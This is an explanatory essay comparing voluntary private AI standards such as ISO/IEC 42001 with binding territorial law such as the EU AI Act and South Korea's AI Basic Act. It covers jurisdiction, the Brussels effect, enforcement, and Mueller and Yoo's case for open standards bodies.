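# Private AI Standards and Territorial Regulation: How Each Crosses Borders

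## What AI standards are and where a state's law stops

A government regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through law, which binds people and firms that have some connection with the government's territory or market. Private organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish standards, which are agreed specifications for a product, a test or an organisational process. Anyone in any country may follow a standard, but nobody has to unless a law or a contract makes it binding. A company can train an AI model in one country and sell access to it in dozens of others on the same day, so the reach of AI governance depends a good deal on how well laws and standards work across borders.

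### What counts as a standard

Most standards settle details that few people outside a trade think about, such as the shape of a USB-C plug, the format of a web page or the distance between two rails. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document for common and repeated use that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, and that is established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Consensus does not require unanimity. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) explains it as general agreement, with no sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned.

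The ISO/IEC definition leaves open whether anyone must comply with a standard, but the part on technical barriers to trade in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* reserves the word "standard" for voluntary documents and calls mandatory ones "technical regulations". The European Union (2024) likewise defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". In everyday usage, a "standard" can also be mandatory. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) gives the example of the US federal "standard" for children's car seats, which is binding law.

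Scholars disagree about how broadly to define a standard. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi use the ISO/IEC definition because the broader one, from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, also includes the work of business consortia and open-source communities, which would add too many documents for their study. The broader definition is more useful for examining what crosses borders, since consortia write much of what AI developers consult.

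Even the broad sense of "standard" excludes AI principles and dominant products. The OECD, UNESCO and many others have issued principles that name aims such as fairness and transparency. A standard is supposed to turn such an aim into steps that one person can carry out and another can check. A single firm's product can become the norm in its market without any agreed document behind it. Mueller and Yoo's example is CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform, which was at one point close to indispensable for training advanced models.

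Lawyers use the word "standard" to mean nearly the opposite. In legal theory, a "rule" is precise and fixed in advance, while a "standard" is open-ended and a judge decides afterwards what it requires. Mueller and Yoo borrow an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein: a ban on driving over 60 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving unreasonably fast is a standard. They argue that, in these terms, AI standards are much closer to rules. This is plainly true of a standard for a plug or a test procedure, but less true of one for running an organisation, which can leave the hard judgment to the organisation.

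### Technical standards and management standards

A technical standard describes a thing or a measurement. It may specify a data format, a testing procedure, or an interface that lets one company's component fit another's. ISO lists several testing standards for AI, including one on assessing how well a machine-learning system classifies items and a series on the quality of training data, one part of which covers quality measures.

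A management standard describes how an organisation should conduct itself. The leading example for AI is ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001. In an organisation that adopts it, senior management first sets an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Staff then assess the risks of the organisation's AI, decide how to treat them, and assess the impact of its systems. They document the work, monitor the results and carry out internal audits. Management reviews the findings, and the organisation corrects what has gone wrong and repeats the process. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt the standard, whatever its size.

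ISO/IEC 42001 does not set how accurate or safe a particular model must be. An organisation may take a risk-based approach and choose the level of control that suits its uses, so two firms can both conform to the standard while one runs a far more dangerous system than the other. An auditor's certificate under a management standard is evidence about the firm, so a buyer or regulator who wants evidence about the model needs a test of the model itself.

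Firms also adopt some standards more readily than others. Roberts and Ziosi observe that companies need little encouragement to adopt interface standards, because products that work together reach a larger market. Standards that protect other people from harm usually need some push from regulators, customers or the firm's concern for its reputation. Much of the effort on AI standards has gone into these protective standards.

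### Who writes them

A standards body is an organisation that develops standards under set procedures. Many such bodies are outside government, so their standards are private in the plain sense of the word. In *International standards and “private standards”* (2010), ISO accepted that "private" could cover any standard from outside government, but warned that readers may take it to mean "self-serving". It preferred to keep the word for standards from consortia, retailers and similar groups, rather than from "formal" bodies such as itself. The distinction has some basis, because ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, and in developing countries these are often government departments. But ISO has no power to make law for anyone, and a firm abroad is as free to ignore its documents as those of a consortium. "Private standard" therefore covers both here.

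"Multistakeholder" has no agreed definition. Mueller and Yoo use it for arrangements in which two or more classes of participant, such as firms, civil society groups, academics and engineers, share authority over a matter of public concern. "Open" is more ambiguous because it can mean that anyone may help write a standard, that anyone may read it for free, or both. ISO/IEC 42001 does not fully meet either condition, since ISO sells the text and outsiders take part mainly through national bodies.

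The main sources of AI standards are these:

- ISO and IEC work through a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42, which ISO dates to 2017. Besides 42001, their texts include ISO/IEC 22989 on concepts and terminology and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management.
- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a global engineering association, publishes process and testing standards, including IEEE 7003-2024 on bias.
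- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has no formal membership, writes the internet's core protocols, on which online AI services run.
- The European Telecommunications Standards Institute, or ETSI (2026), released EN 304 223 in January 2026, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems.
- CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published by their joint AI committee and 35 in development.
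- The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led consortium, writes technical standards for certifying where a piece of media came from.
- MLCommons, a consortium of several kinds of participant, develops benchmarks for the performance, quality and safety of AI systems.
- The Frontier Model Forum, a small alliance of leading developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), identifies best practices for developing such models safely and securely.

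These bodies work together and texts pass between them. IEEE, ETSI and MLCommons all have liaison status with SC 42, according to ISO. CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026 without changes. Under the European bodies' internal regulations, the national standards organisations of 34 countries then had until September to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The 34 countries include Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, which are not in the EU. No parliament voted on any of this, and the obligation applied only to the standards organisations, so no company in those countries came under a duty to follow the text.

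CEN and CENELEC also write harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests to support EU laws. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), a product that meets such a standard can be presumed to conform to the requirements of the law it supports. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records that EN 18286, which covers quality management under the AI Act, has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026.

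The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its influential AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and it belongs in none of these groups. The framework is free to read and voluntary to use, and it describes internal processes for handling AI risk much as a management standard does. Because a federal agency wrote it, it is not a private standard, but it crosses borders like one, since a company in Seoul can adopt it without US permission. The framework also borrows from international standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that NIST drew heavily on ISO's standards for risk management and on ISO/IEC's AI terminology.

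### Where a state's law stops

International lawyers insist on a distinction between prescribing and enforcing. To prescribe is to make a rule that applies to certain conduct, and to enforce is to compel somebody to obey it, by searching an office, seizing money or making an arrest. States have considerable freedom to prescribe rules for conduct abroad but very little to enforce them there. Mueller and Yoo give the usual account, that a sovereign's commands typically have no effect outside its jurisdiction, which is a fair summary but omits this distinction.

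States ordinarily regulate on the basis of territory, which covers what happens on their soil, including what foreigners do and sell there. They may also regulate on the basis of nationality, by forbidding their own citizens and companies to do abroad what they forbid them at home. The claim that a state may regulate foreign conduct because of its effects within that state is more contested. A US appeals court accepted this claim in a 1945 case about the aluminium trade. It held that American competition law could apply to cartel agreements that foreign companies had made outside the United States, provided that the companies meant to affect imports into the country and did affect them. This basis is hard to limit, since a product on sale worldwide has effects nearly everywhere. Many modern statutes rely on a narrower link with the state's market. The EU AI Act, for example, covers foreign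 providers that place AI systems on the EU market.

These grounds overlap. Suppose a Canadian company trains a model in a data centre in Iceland and sells it to hospitals in Brazil. Canada can regulate the company as its national, Iceland can regulate the data centre, and Brazil can regulate the sale. No state has to give way merely because another also has a claim, so the company may owe three sets of duties for one model.

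The classic authority on enforcement is the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose from a collision on the high seas between a French and a Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after his ship reached Constantinople, and France protested. The Permanent Court of International Justice found nothing in international law to prevent the trial. It also held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Turkey could therefore apply its criminal law to an event outside its territory because the officer had come into port, but it could not have sent police to Marseille to arrest him.

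A regulator can fine a foreign AI company and collect the money if the company has an office, staff or a bank account in the country. Otherwise, it needs help from the company's home state. Courts in many countries will often enforce a foreign judgment for a private debt but refuse to collect another government's penalties. Without that help, the regulator can still threaten to shut the company out of the market. This threat can be effective when the market is large and the company wants to sell there, but not otherwise.

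A standards body needs no jurisdiction over the firms that use its standards. A firm in Nairobi can follow a standard published in Geneva without any government's consent, as long as local law does not require something incompatible. If the firm later drops the standard, the standards body can do very little. Any sanction has to come from a certifier that withdraws a certificate, a customer that sues for breach of contract, or a state that has written the standard into its law.

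### Systems that connect and compliance that counts twice

People on every side of the debate say they want AI governance to be "interoperable", but they do not always mean the same thing. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) distinguish two senses. Technical interoperability means that different systems, services or platforms connect and work together. Regulatory interoperability means that rules intentionally overlap and are consistent, for instance when several countries build the same standard into their regulations. For a company, rules are interoperable in practice if one set of compliance work, or one body of evidence, satisfies more than one authority. Similar wording is not enough, because two countries might both require a risk assessment and each refuse to accept the one prepared for the other.

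Internet standards spread across the world largely because of technical pressure, since a network that rejected the common protocols could not exchange traffic with the rest. AI developers face much less of this pressure. A developer can adapt a system to one country's requirements without breaking anyone else's system, as Mueller and Yoo concede, and Roberts and Ziosi remark that AI "is not like a rail gauge". C2PA's work is probably an exception, because a label recording a picture's origin is of little use if other companies' software cannot read it. For most AI standards, though, the reason to adopt a common text is that it may save a firm from repeating the same compliance work. Whether it does depends on what regulators agree to accept.

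Writers on AI governance share this common ground but divide into three groups. Supporters of open private standards, including Mueller and Yoo, hold that voluntary standards that anyone may read and help write will spread AI governance across borders better than law can. Supporters of binding law answer that only a state can compel a firm to do what it would rather not, and that a state's rules will spread abroad if its market is large enough. A third group wants legislators to set the obligations and standards bodies to supply the technical detail, so that a standard that can spread freely across borders also has legal force wherever a state adopts it.

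## The case for open private standards

AI developers, their customers and the courts will need detailed descriptions of what a safe or fair system looks like. Mueller and Yoo's main question is who should write them, and their answer is private standards bodies that work in the open, with governments in a supporting role. One of their main reasons is that such bodies can coordinate practice across borders better than legislatures can.

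### The argument from scale

A legislature can command the firms within its reach, but a developer elsewhere may have no reason to obey. Mueller and Yoo argue that people can help write a standard and adopt it wherever they live if the standards body lets anyone take part in the drafting and publishes the result free of charge. A developer in Jakarta could start using a free test procedure right away, but would have less reason to adopt one that they had to buy or that they suspected foreign competitors had written to suit themselves.

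A shared standard can reduce the cost of selling an AI system in several countries. Suppose five countries each require a recruitment tool to pass a bias test, and each specifies its own test data, measure and report. The developer must run five tests and may have to maintain five versions of the tool. If all five countries accept one published standard, the developer can build one version, test it once and sell it in all of them. Mueller and Yoo expect this to ease trade for multinational firms that would otherwise face a "patchwork of conflicting national requirements". But each country with its own rules must first agree to accept the standard.

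Countries with little AI expertise could gain as well. A published standard records what experienced developers have learned, so a ministry or start-up in a poorer country can adopt working practices instead of inventing its own. Mueller and Yoo think this would help developing countries build domestic capacity and play a larger part in the AI economy. They give no example of this happening with AI, and the benefit depends on whether practices from rich countries suit the places that adopt them.

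The number of existing standards makes the promise of a single system look weaker. Schiff's *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* describes hundreds of potentially overlapping standards, which create redundancy, confusion inside organisations and superficial compliance. Private standards might leave a firm with a patchwork of rules, as territorial laws do. Yoo himself doubts in a follow-up essay, *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (2026), that one standard could govern uses as different as self-driving cars, health care and criminal law, and expects each industry to have its own set. The saving from shared standards is therefore most plausible within an industry. A maker of medical AI might meet one standard in twenty countries, while the developer of a general-purpose model for hospitals, banks and police forces would have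 to meet several.

### Comparing real institutions

Mueller and Yoo look for the "second-best" arrangement, meaning the one that does better than the available alternatives, and do not claim that standards are ideal. An ideal or "first-best" system would be democratically accountable, expert, precise, quick to change and cheap to enforce. No institution can have all these qualities because they conflict with one another. The consultation that makes a rule democratic also makes it slow, and the people who know most about a technology often profit from it.

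Mueller and Yoo draw on the economist Harold Demsetz, who in 1969 criticised the "nirvana approach" of comparing an imperfect institution with an ideal one, when the real choice is between imperfect institutions. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), published by the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank, quotes the three fallacies he thought this approach encouraged. In the "grass is always greener" fallacy, people assume that the alternative works better without examining it. In the "free lunch" fallacy they ignore its costs, and in the "people could be different" fallacy they expect those involved to behave better than people actually do. Mueller and Yoo use the point against critics who reject standards because industry has a large influence on how they are written. Lobbyists also try to influence legislatures and agencies, so the critics need to show that law is less affected.

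The method is sound but hard to apply evenly. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz himself of the nirvana approach, because his famous work on property rights claimed to compare institutions but analysed only one. Mueller and Yoo run a similar risk. They compare actual legislation, defects included, with a standards regime that is partly hypothetical. The legislation is chiefly the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful models that the governor vetoed in 2024. The advantages of the standards regime depend on a "thoughtful institutional design" that, they acknowledge, several leading bodies lack. They single out ISO and IEC, which charge for their texts and offer only indirect participation, and so fail both conditions of the argument from scale. In a strict second-best comparison of the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, both as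 they stand, the standard would lose much of its claim to be open to all.

Mueller and Yoo also acknowledge that a complete analysis would cover every combination of institutions, but for reasons of space they mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation. Their chief example of traditional regulation, the AI Act, relies on harmonised standards for much of its technical detail. Even if private standards work better than regulation alone, a combination of the two might work better than either.

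### Choice, expertise and speed

Mueller and Yoo claim three other advantages for standards, each relevant to borders. The first is that voluntary standards compete. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way of connecting devices to a local network, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. Standards bodies compete too. In the mid-1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and other early browser developers grew tired of the IETF's slow pace and set up the World Wide Web Consortium to standardise the web. A firm can drop a poor standard and keep its customers, but to escape a country's law it usually has to give up that country's market.

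AI experts are scarce, and governments have trouble hiring them. Mueller and Yoo cite private salaries of up to $800,000 for new AI PhDs, which few governments can match and small ones cannot come close to. Standards bodies can draw on engineers from firms and universities in many countries, so a state with hardly any specialists of its own can still use those engineers' work.

The third advantage is speed. EU officials spent more than a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system would serve a particular purpose, and legislators had to overhaul it after ChatGPT appeared. The AI Act and SB 1047 also tied duties to the amount of computation used to train a model, with thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. According to Mueller and Yoo, several commentators think the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with far less computation,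 would have made California's threshold obsolete before it took effect. If many countries had copied such a threshold, each would have to amend its own law, while a standards body could revise one text for everybody. This helps only if the body acts quickly, but consensus takes time, and Mueller and Yoo warn that beyond a certain point, extra participants cause gridlock and add little legitimacy.

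### The contest over internet protocols

The best-known precedent for this view is a contest in the 1980s and early 1990s over how computers on different networks should exchange data. In the late 1970s, ISO set out to write a comprehensive set of network standards called Open Systems Interconnection, or OSI. Russell (2013) writes in *The Internet That Wasn't* that if the plan had succeeded, the internet as we know it would never have appeared. ISO usually waited for a technology to settle before standardising it, but this time its committees designed the architecture in advance. Many governments backed the effort, and from 1990 the US government required its agencies to specify OSI when they bought new network products.

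The IETF's engineers wanted to see a proposal running on real machines before they approved it, and they judged it on technical merit. In 1992 one of them, David Clark, rejected "kings, presidents, and voting" in favor of "rough consensus and running code". Russell argues in *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006) that the latter phrase captures political values as well as technical ones. The rival OSI standards proved far too complex to be practical, and their designers had misjudged what users wanted from a network. The internet protocols prevailed and spread around the world without a treaty.

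Mueller and Yoo tell this story mainly as a warning against standardising too early, and it is persuasive as one. If a committee standardises an AI safety technique that nobody has tried, firms may ignore it, or adopt it and gain only an illusion of safety. Mueller and Yoo also acknowledge the counterargument that the public may suffer avoidable harm while engineers wait for proven methods.

The story is weaker evidence that private standards outdo law. ISO is a private body in the broad sense, so both sides were writing private standards. The outcome does show that government backing could not make a bad standard succeed. The US Department of Defense also helped the winning side by paying for much of the early research and making the computers on its own network switch to the new protocols on 1 January 1983.

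The internet protocols also spread because networks had to connect, and few AI standards meet a similar need. A firm that tests its system for bias gains nothing when a competitor does the same, and may save money by letting the competitor bear the cost alone. The comparison is also a little awkward because the most prominent writers of AI standards today are ISO, whose method lost in the contest over internet protocols, and its partner IEC.

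### What the advocates concede

Mueller and Yoo make concessions that narrow the argument from scale. They accept that AI needs global uniformity much less than the internet does, which leaves cheaper compliance and shared know-how as the main reasons for a common standard. They also accept that a private standard fails wherever national law conflicts with it. If a standard requires developers to publish details of their training data and a country forbids this, a firm there has to obey the law, however many firms elsewhere follow the standard.

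Mueller and Yoo's largest concession is that governments could agree on uniform rules and each enact them at home, which would "arguably be more effective" than private standards at harmonising practice. Unlike a standards body, governments can remove the conflicting laws.

They prefer standards anyway because they doubt that governments will agree. They think treaty-making is slow, leaves the drafting to officials with limited technical knowledge, and brings in disputes over national values, tolerance for risk and geopolitical rivalry. Their evidence comes from digital trade. The negotiations that created the WTO adopted an open-ended exception instead of settling the dispute over privacy and data flows, and they say that later talks on e-commerce collapsed in 2023 after persistent disagreements and an abrupt US withdrawal.

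After the United States withdrew its support for proposed rules on cross-border data flows, the digital trade talks continued, and in July 2024 the negotiators published a text without those rules. "Collapsed" is therefore too strong a description of the talks. They support the milder claim that states can agree on the easier parts of digital policy and tend to leave out the hard ones. An AI treaty might also leave out the hard parts.

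Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that a benchmark for bias contains a judgment about how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. Engineers from countries that disagree about this will still disagree in a standards committee, and their governments may try to influence the result. Mueller and Yoo reply that such interference would be worse if states formally controlled the drafting. That is probably right, but it gives no reason to expect agreement on a demanding standard.

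### Business support for the same view

Business groups make a similar case with fewer reservations. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) represents more than 45 million companies in over 170 countries. Its policy paper *AI governance and standards* (July 2025) urges governments to prioritise "industry-driven and globally recognised standards" over strictly national or regional approaches to compliance. The ICC worries that the EU's own standards for the AI Act could fragment markets, and wants regional standards to be identical to international ones wherever possible. It also argues that international standards lower barriers to entry for small firms.

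The ICC is less concerned about openness than Mueller and Yoo are. It treats ISO/IEC 42001 as the cornerstone of AI standards and does not object to the price. It also asks more of governments. It says standards are "not a substitute for the role of governments", and it wants governments to cite them in law, use them in public purchasing and consider accepting conformity with them as sufficient proof of compliance. These proposals are close to the third view, in which legislators give standards legal force.

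The ICC's members have an interest in the outcome because they would save money if fewer governments wrote their own technical requirements, and they would have a large say in whatever replaced them. The ICC also asks for public funding and tax incentives for companies that take part in standards work. Companies know best what duplicate compliance costs them, so their evidence on that deserves weight. But they are less reliable judges of whether a common standard would protect the public as effectively as the rules it replaced.

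Other supporters have affiliations that may interest readers. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, announced in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance* that he would research frontier AI standards and best practices developed outside government but with government oversight. He disclosed that he would do this work as a consultant to Fathom, an AI governance non-profit. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank that tends to be sceptical of regulation, lists Mueller and Yoo's article as affiliate scholarship. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge support from the National Research Foundation of Korea.

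### Why a firm would follow a voluntary standard

Mueller and Yoo accept that a voluntary standard, such as one against algorithmic bias, may cost a firm money without any quick return, and that firms might favour whichever standards body asks least of them. They expect the threat of regulation, existing law and reputation to limit this tendency.

The threat of legislation gives firms a reason to regulate themselves. If voluntary efforts look inadequate, legislators may impose something stricter and more disruptive, so a firm can treat a good standard as insurance. Mueller and Yoo want governments to keep the threat credible by monitoring the industry and periodically reconsidering whether to step in.

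*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how firms can prevent regulation by restraining themselves. Consumers who want a law must spend time and money to get one, so firms can restrain themselves just enough that the law's remaining benefit is no longer worth the expense. In data on toxic chemicals, the three economists found that firms reduced their releases when conservation groups gained members, which the economists took as a sign that regulation had become more likely. The reasoning also implies that voluntary restraint can fall short of what the law would have required, because firms need only do enough to prevent the law, and that the gap can grow as political action becomes harder.

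Political action is very hard for people outside the developer's country. Voters in Kenya cannot threaten an American developer with a Californian statute. Their own government can threaten it with a Kenyan one, but the developer will care only if it has staff, assets or valuable customers in Kenya. Territorial law depends on the same things to be effective, so threatening a developer with a law works only where the law itself would.

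The theory behind this reply has the same weakness. In "responsive regulation", a regulator begins with persuasion and keeps heavier sanctions in reserve. Abbott and Snidal point out in *Taking Responsive Regulation Transnational* (2013) that its designers had in mind a single domestic agency with clear jurisdiction and the power to impose stringent sanctions. Across borders there are many regulators, with limited information and authority and only modest sanctions. Abbott and Snidal see a partial remedy in international organisations, which can support private schemes and bring reputational and market pressure on firms that defect. In *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2009), however, they had found a significant shortage of such support, which they called an "orchestration deficit".

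The threat has also weakened where it used to be credible. Yoo describes a shift in several major jurisdictions from preventing harm to promoting growth. The Trump administration replaced its predecessor's executive order on AI with one aimed at removing regulatory barriers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and Australia has shelved its plan for mandatory guardrails. Yoo presents this shift as an opportunity for standards, but it also gives firms less reason to choose demanding ones. Some pressure remains. Yoo also notes a new Californian law that requires AI developers to share summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

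The second reply, existing law, is also territorial. An American employer who uses AI to choose staff must still obey laws against discrimination, and people injured by a careless developer can sue. Mueller and Yoo argue that firms will adopt standards to reduce these risks and to have something to show a court. They make this argument for the United States "at least", and a firm feels this pressure only where the law gives victims a claim and a court can hear it. A firm's promise to follow a standard also needs legal enforcement. For this, Mueller and Yoo look to public authorities such as the US Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public.

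This is consistent with Mueller and Yoo's argument, since they always meant government to serve as a backstop. But it reduces the advantage of standards across borders. A developer anywhere can use the text, while much of the pressure to follow it comes from a limited number of states with capable courts, regulators or large markets. That may be enough if firms that adopt a standard under pressure in one country then apply it everywhere. It does little for people who depend on a developer that faces no credible threat in its home state or main markets.

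Reputation depends less on territory. Mueller and Yoo imagine firms leaving an open standards body for a more lenient one, while academics and civil society groups stay and write a stricter standard. Firms that then chose the weaker standard would risk a public backlash in any country where people learned of it. On their account, though, firms would fear the backlash partly because it would lead to regulation. The rest of the pressure falls mainly on well-known companies, and only if outsiders can compare the two standards.

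Yoo adds a commercial reason to comply that doesn't depend on the threat of new law. Several companies often contribute to one AI product. One supplies data, another trains the base model, a third adapts it and a fourth sells the application. Each needs assurance about the component it builds on. A bank in Frankfurt can write a standard into its contract with a developer in Toronto whether or not either government has an AI law. This reason probably crosses borders more easily than any other. It works best for qualities the buyer wants, such as reliability, and less well for preventing harm to people outside the contract.

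## The case for binding law

A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI recruitment tool usually has no contract with the tool's developer. She did not choose the tool and may not know that the employer used one. Supporters of binding law think that AI governance should protect people in her position first, and that a developer's promise to follow a standard does little for them. They want legislators to set the developer's duties, a public authority to enforce them and a court to hear her claim.

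Regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as the legal scholar Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, while the EU chose binding rules. Supporters of binding law therefore rely heavily on the EU AI Act, and they have to explain how an EU law can help people outside the EU.

### Laws written to cover foreign firms

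Legislators can write a law to cover firms abroad, as the EU did in Article 2 of its AI Act. The Act applies to any "provider" that places an AI system or a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges. A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The Act also covers "deployers", the organisations that use AI systems in their work, if they are in the EU.

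Article 2 also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if anyone uses their system's output in the EU. Without this rule, a bank in Milan could avoid the Act by having a contractor abroad run a high-risk system on its loan applicants and send back only the scores.

The limits of this clause are unclear. Data Protection Ireland's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that an explanatory recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article has no such condition. A consultancy in São Paulo might use AI to assess job candidates for a Brazilian client, which then forwards the report to its Lisbon office. If the consultancy never intended this, the recital would exclude it, but the article might cover it. Either version is broader than the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers firms with no EU establishment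 only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

The Act exempts military and national security systems, systems built solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. It also probably does not apply to a laboratory outside the EU that trains a dangerous model, uses it only internally, and sends no output to the EU.

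Regulators can struggle to contact a foreign provider, let alone inspect it. Article 22 of the EU AI Act therefore requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before they sell a high-risk system there. The representative checks that the provider has completed the required paperwork and conformity assessment, keeps the key documents for ten years and gives the authorities information on request. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the regulator why. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has imposed a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models, except for open-source models that pose no systemic risk.

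For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act's duty to appoint a representative now applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes the July 2026 amendments that postponed many of the high-risk rules. Even when the duty applies, a representative gives the regulator someone to question but does not give it access to the provider's money.

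South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar scope. The law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the Act applies to AI outside the country that affects Korean users or markets. It took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the legal publisher Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. Large foreign firms without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. The US International Trade Administration lists three thresholds for this duty: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in Korea. A firm below these thresholds may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order.

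IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that these thresholds shield all but the largest technology companies. The criticism is fair when applied to the requirement to appoint a representative in Korea. Smaller foreign firms must still follow the Act, but the ministry may have nobody in the country to hold responsible if they don't.

### How a market can spread a law

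A law may also change products in countries where it does not apply. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. She argued that EU rules spread through markets when five conditions hold. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to regulate it and strict rules. The targets of the rules must also be "inelastic", meaning they cannot easily move away, and firms must find it hard to make separate compliant and non-compliant versions of their products.

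*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) adapted these conditions to the AI Act as the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021. The paper appeared before ChatGPT and before legislators settled the final text, so its forecasts are dated, but its account of the mechanism is still useful. A firm first decides whether EU sales are worth the cost of compliance. If it stays in the EU market, it then decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or make another version for the rest of the world.

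Market size affects both decisions. A large EU market gives the firm a reason to stay, and if Europe also accounts for a large share of its worldwide sales, the firm has more reason to design all its products to EU rules. Siegmann and Anderljung thought AI met this condition well because a few multinational companies served much of the market. They expected less effect on products that tend to be regional, such as credit-scoring systems and many government applications.

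Regulatory capacity means the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish those who break them. Clear rules are cheaper to follow, and customers abroad may take compliance with EU rules as a sign of quality. Siegmann and Anderljung rated the EU's regulatory capacity highly, but its record on AI has since been mixed. The Council of the EU's text of the 2026 amendments refers to the "delayed preparation of standards" that were supposed to show providers of high-risk systems how to comply.

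EU rules must also be stricter than others in at least some respects, or a firm that already meets another country's rules will have nothing to change. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to pass anything stricter. China had regulated recommendation algorithms sooner and more stringently than they expected the EU to, so any influence in that area was more likely to come from China.

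Bradford describes consumer markets as inelastic targets because a company can move its headquarters to escape a rule, but Europe's consumers stay where they are. Siegmann and Anderljung also consider how buyers and sellers respond when compliance makes a product more expensive or less useful. If Europeans stop buying it, the firm has less reason to stay in the European market. The firm also has more reason to offer a different version elsewhere if customers there dislike the compliant one. An AI developer cannot avoid the Act by moving to Singapore, but it can withhold a model from Europe.

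The last condition, non-divisibility, varies most from one AI rule to the next. Suppose a separate version of a recruitment tool for customers outside the EU would cost its developer €2 million a year, while extending EU testing and record-keeping to those customers would cost €1 million. The developer would sell one version everywhere. If the rules also required a person to review every decision, at a further €5 million outside the EU, it would sell two versions. Siegmann and Anderljung expected division to be expensive where a rule affects an early stage of development, because the firm would have to maintain two technology stacks. By contrast, a developer can easily limit to Europe a notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot.

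They concluded that parts of the Act were likely to have this *de facto* effect, in which firms change what they sell abroad. It was most likely for some high-risk systems, especially medical devices and certain tools for managing workers. The high-risk category as a whole was estimated at 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Requirements for risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity were more likely to spread than outright bans, because a firm can obey a ban by withdrawing the product from Europe and selling it elsewhere. Some of the EU's strictest rules may therefore have the least effect abroad.

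Like a private standard, the *de facto* effect also depends on voluntary compliance. A firm that applies EU rules in Kenya can stop when doing so is no longer profitable. Its duty in Europe still matters, because the firm has already paid to develop a compliant product and may save money by using it elsewhere. But its Kenyan customers get only the product, without the legal rights that a European customer would have.

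### When other legislatures copy

Those customers gain legal rights if their own legislature adopts similar rules. This is the *de jure* Brussels effect, and Siegmann and Anderljung describe four routes to it. A government may copy an EU law because it expects the law to work, or accept EU ideas in international negotiations. Multinationals that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home, so that local competitors bear the same costs. The EU may also pressure other countries through trade conditions.

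Copying has the best record of spreading EU rules abroad. More than a dozen countries adopted rules influenced by the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, and China and California have passed privacy laws that resemble the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung could find only one EU measure, an environmental management scheme, that had demonstrably spread through lobbying, though that route sounds plausible. They thought trade pressure was currently an implausible way to spread AI rules, and that the US federal government was unlikely to adopt rules like the EU's.

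Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge that influence is hard to tell from coincidence, because two governments may respond to the same problem in similar ways. South Korea's use of local representatives is therefore weak evidence that it copied the EU. Copying a law also doesn't guarantee similar results. The product liability directive led to little significant litigation even within the EU, and Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that its spread abroad may have had limited practical effects. A country that adopts the AI Act's wording without funding a regulator could see even less effect.

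### Sanctions and remedies

Supporters of binding law put great weight on enforcement. A standards body can do little to a firm that drops its standard. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, a company with small European sales can still face a large fine. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the market.

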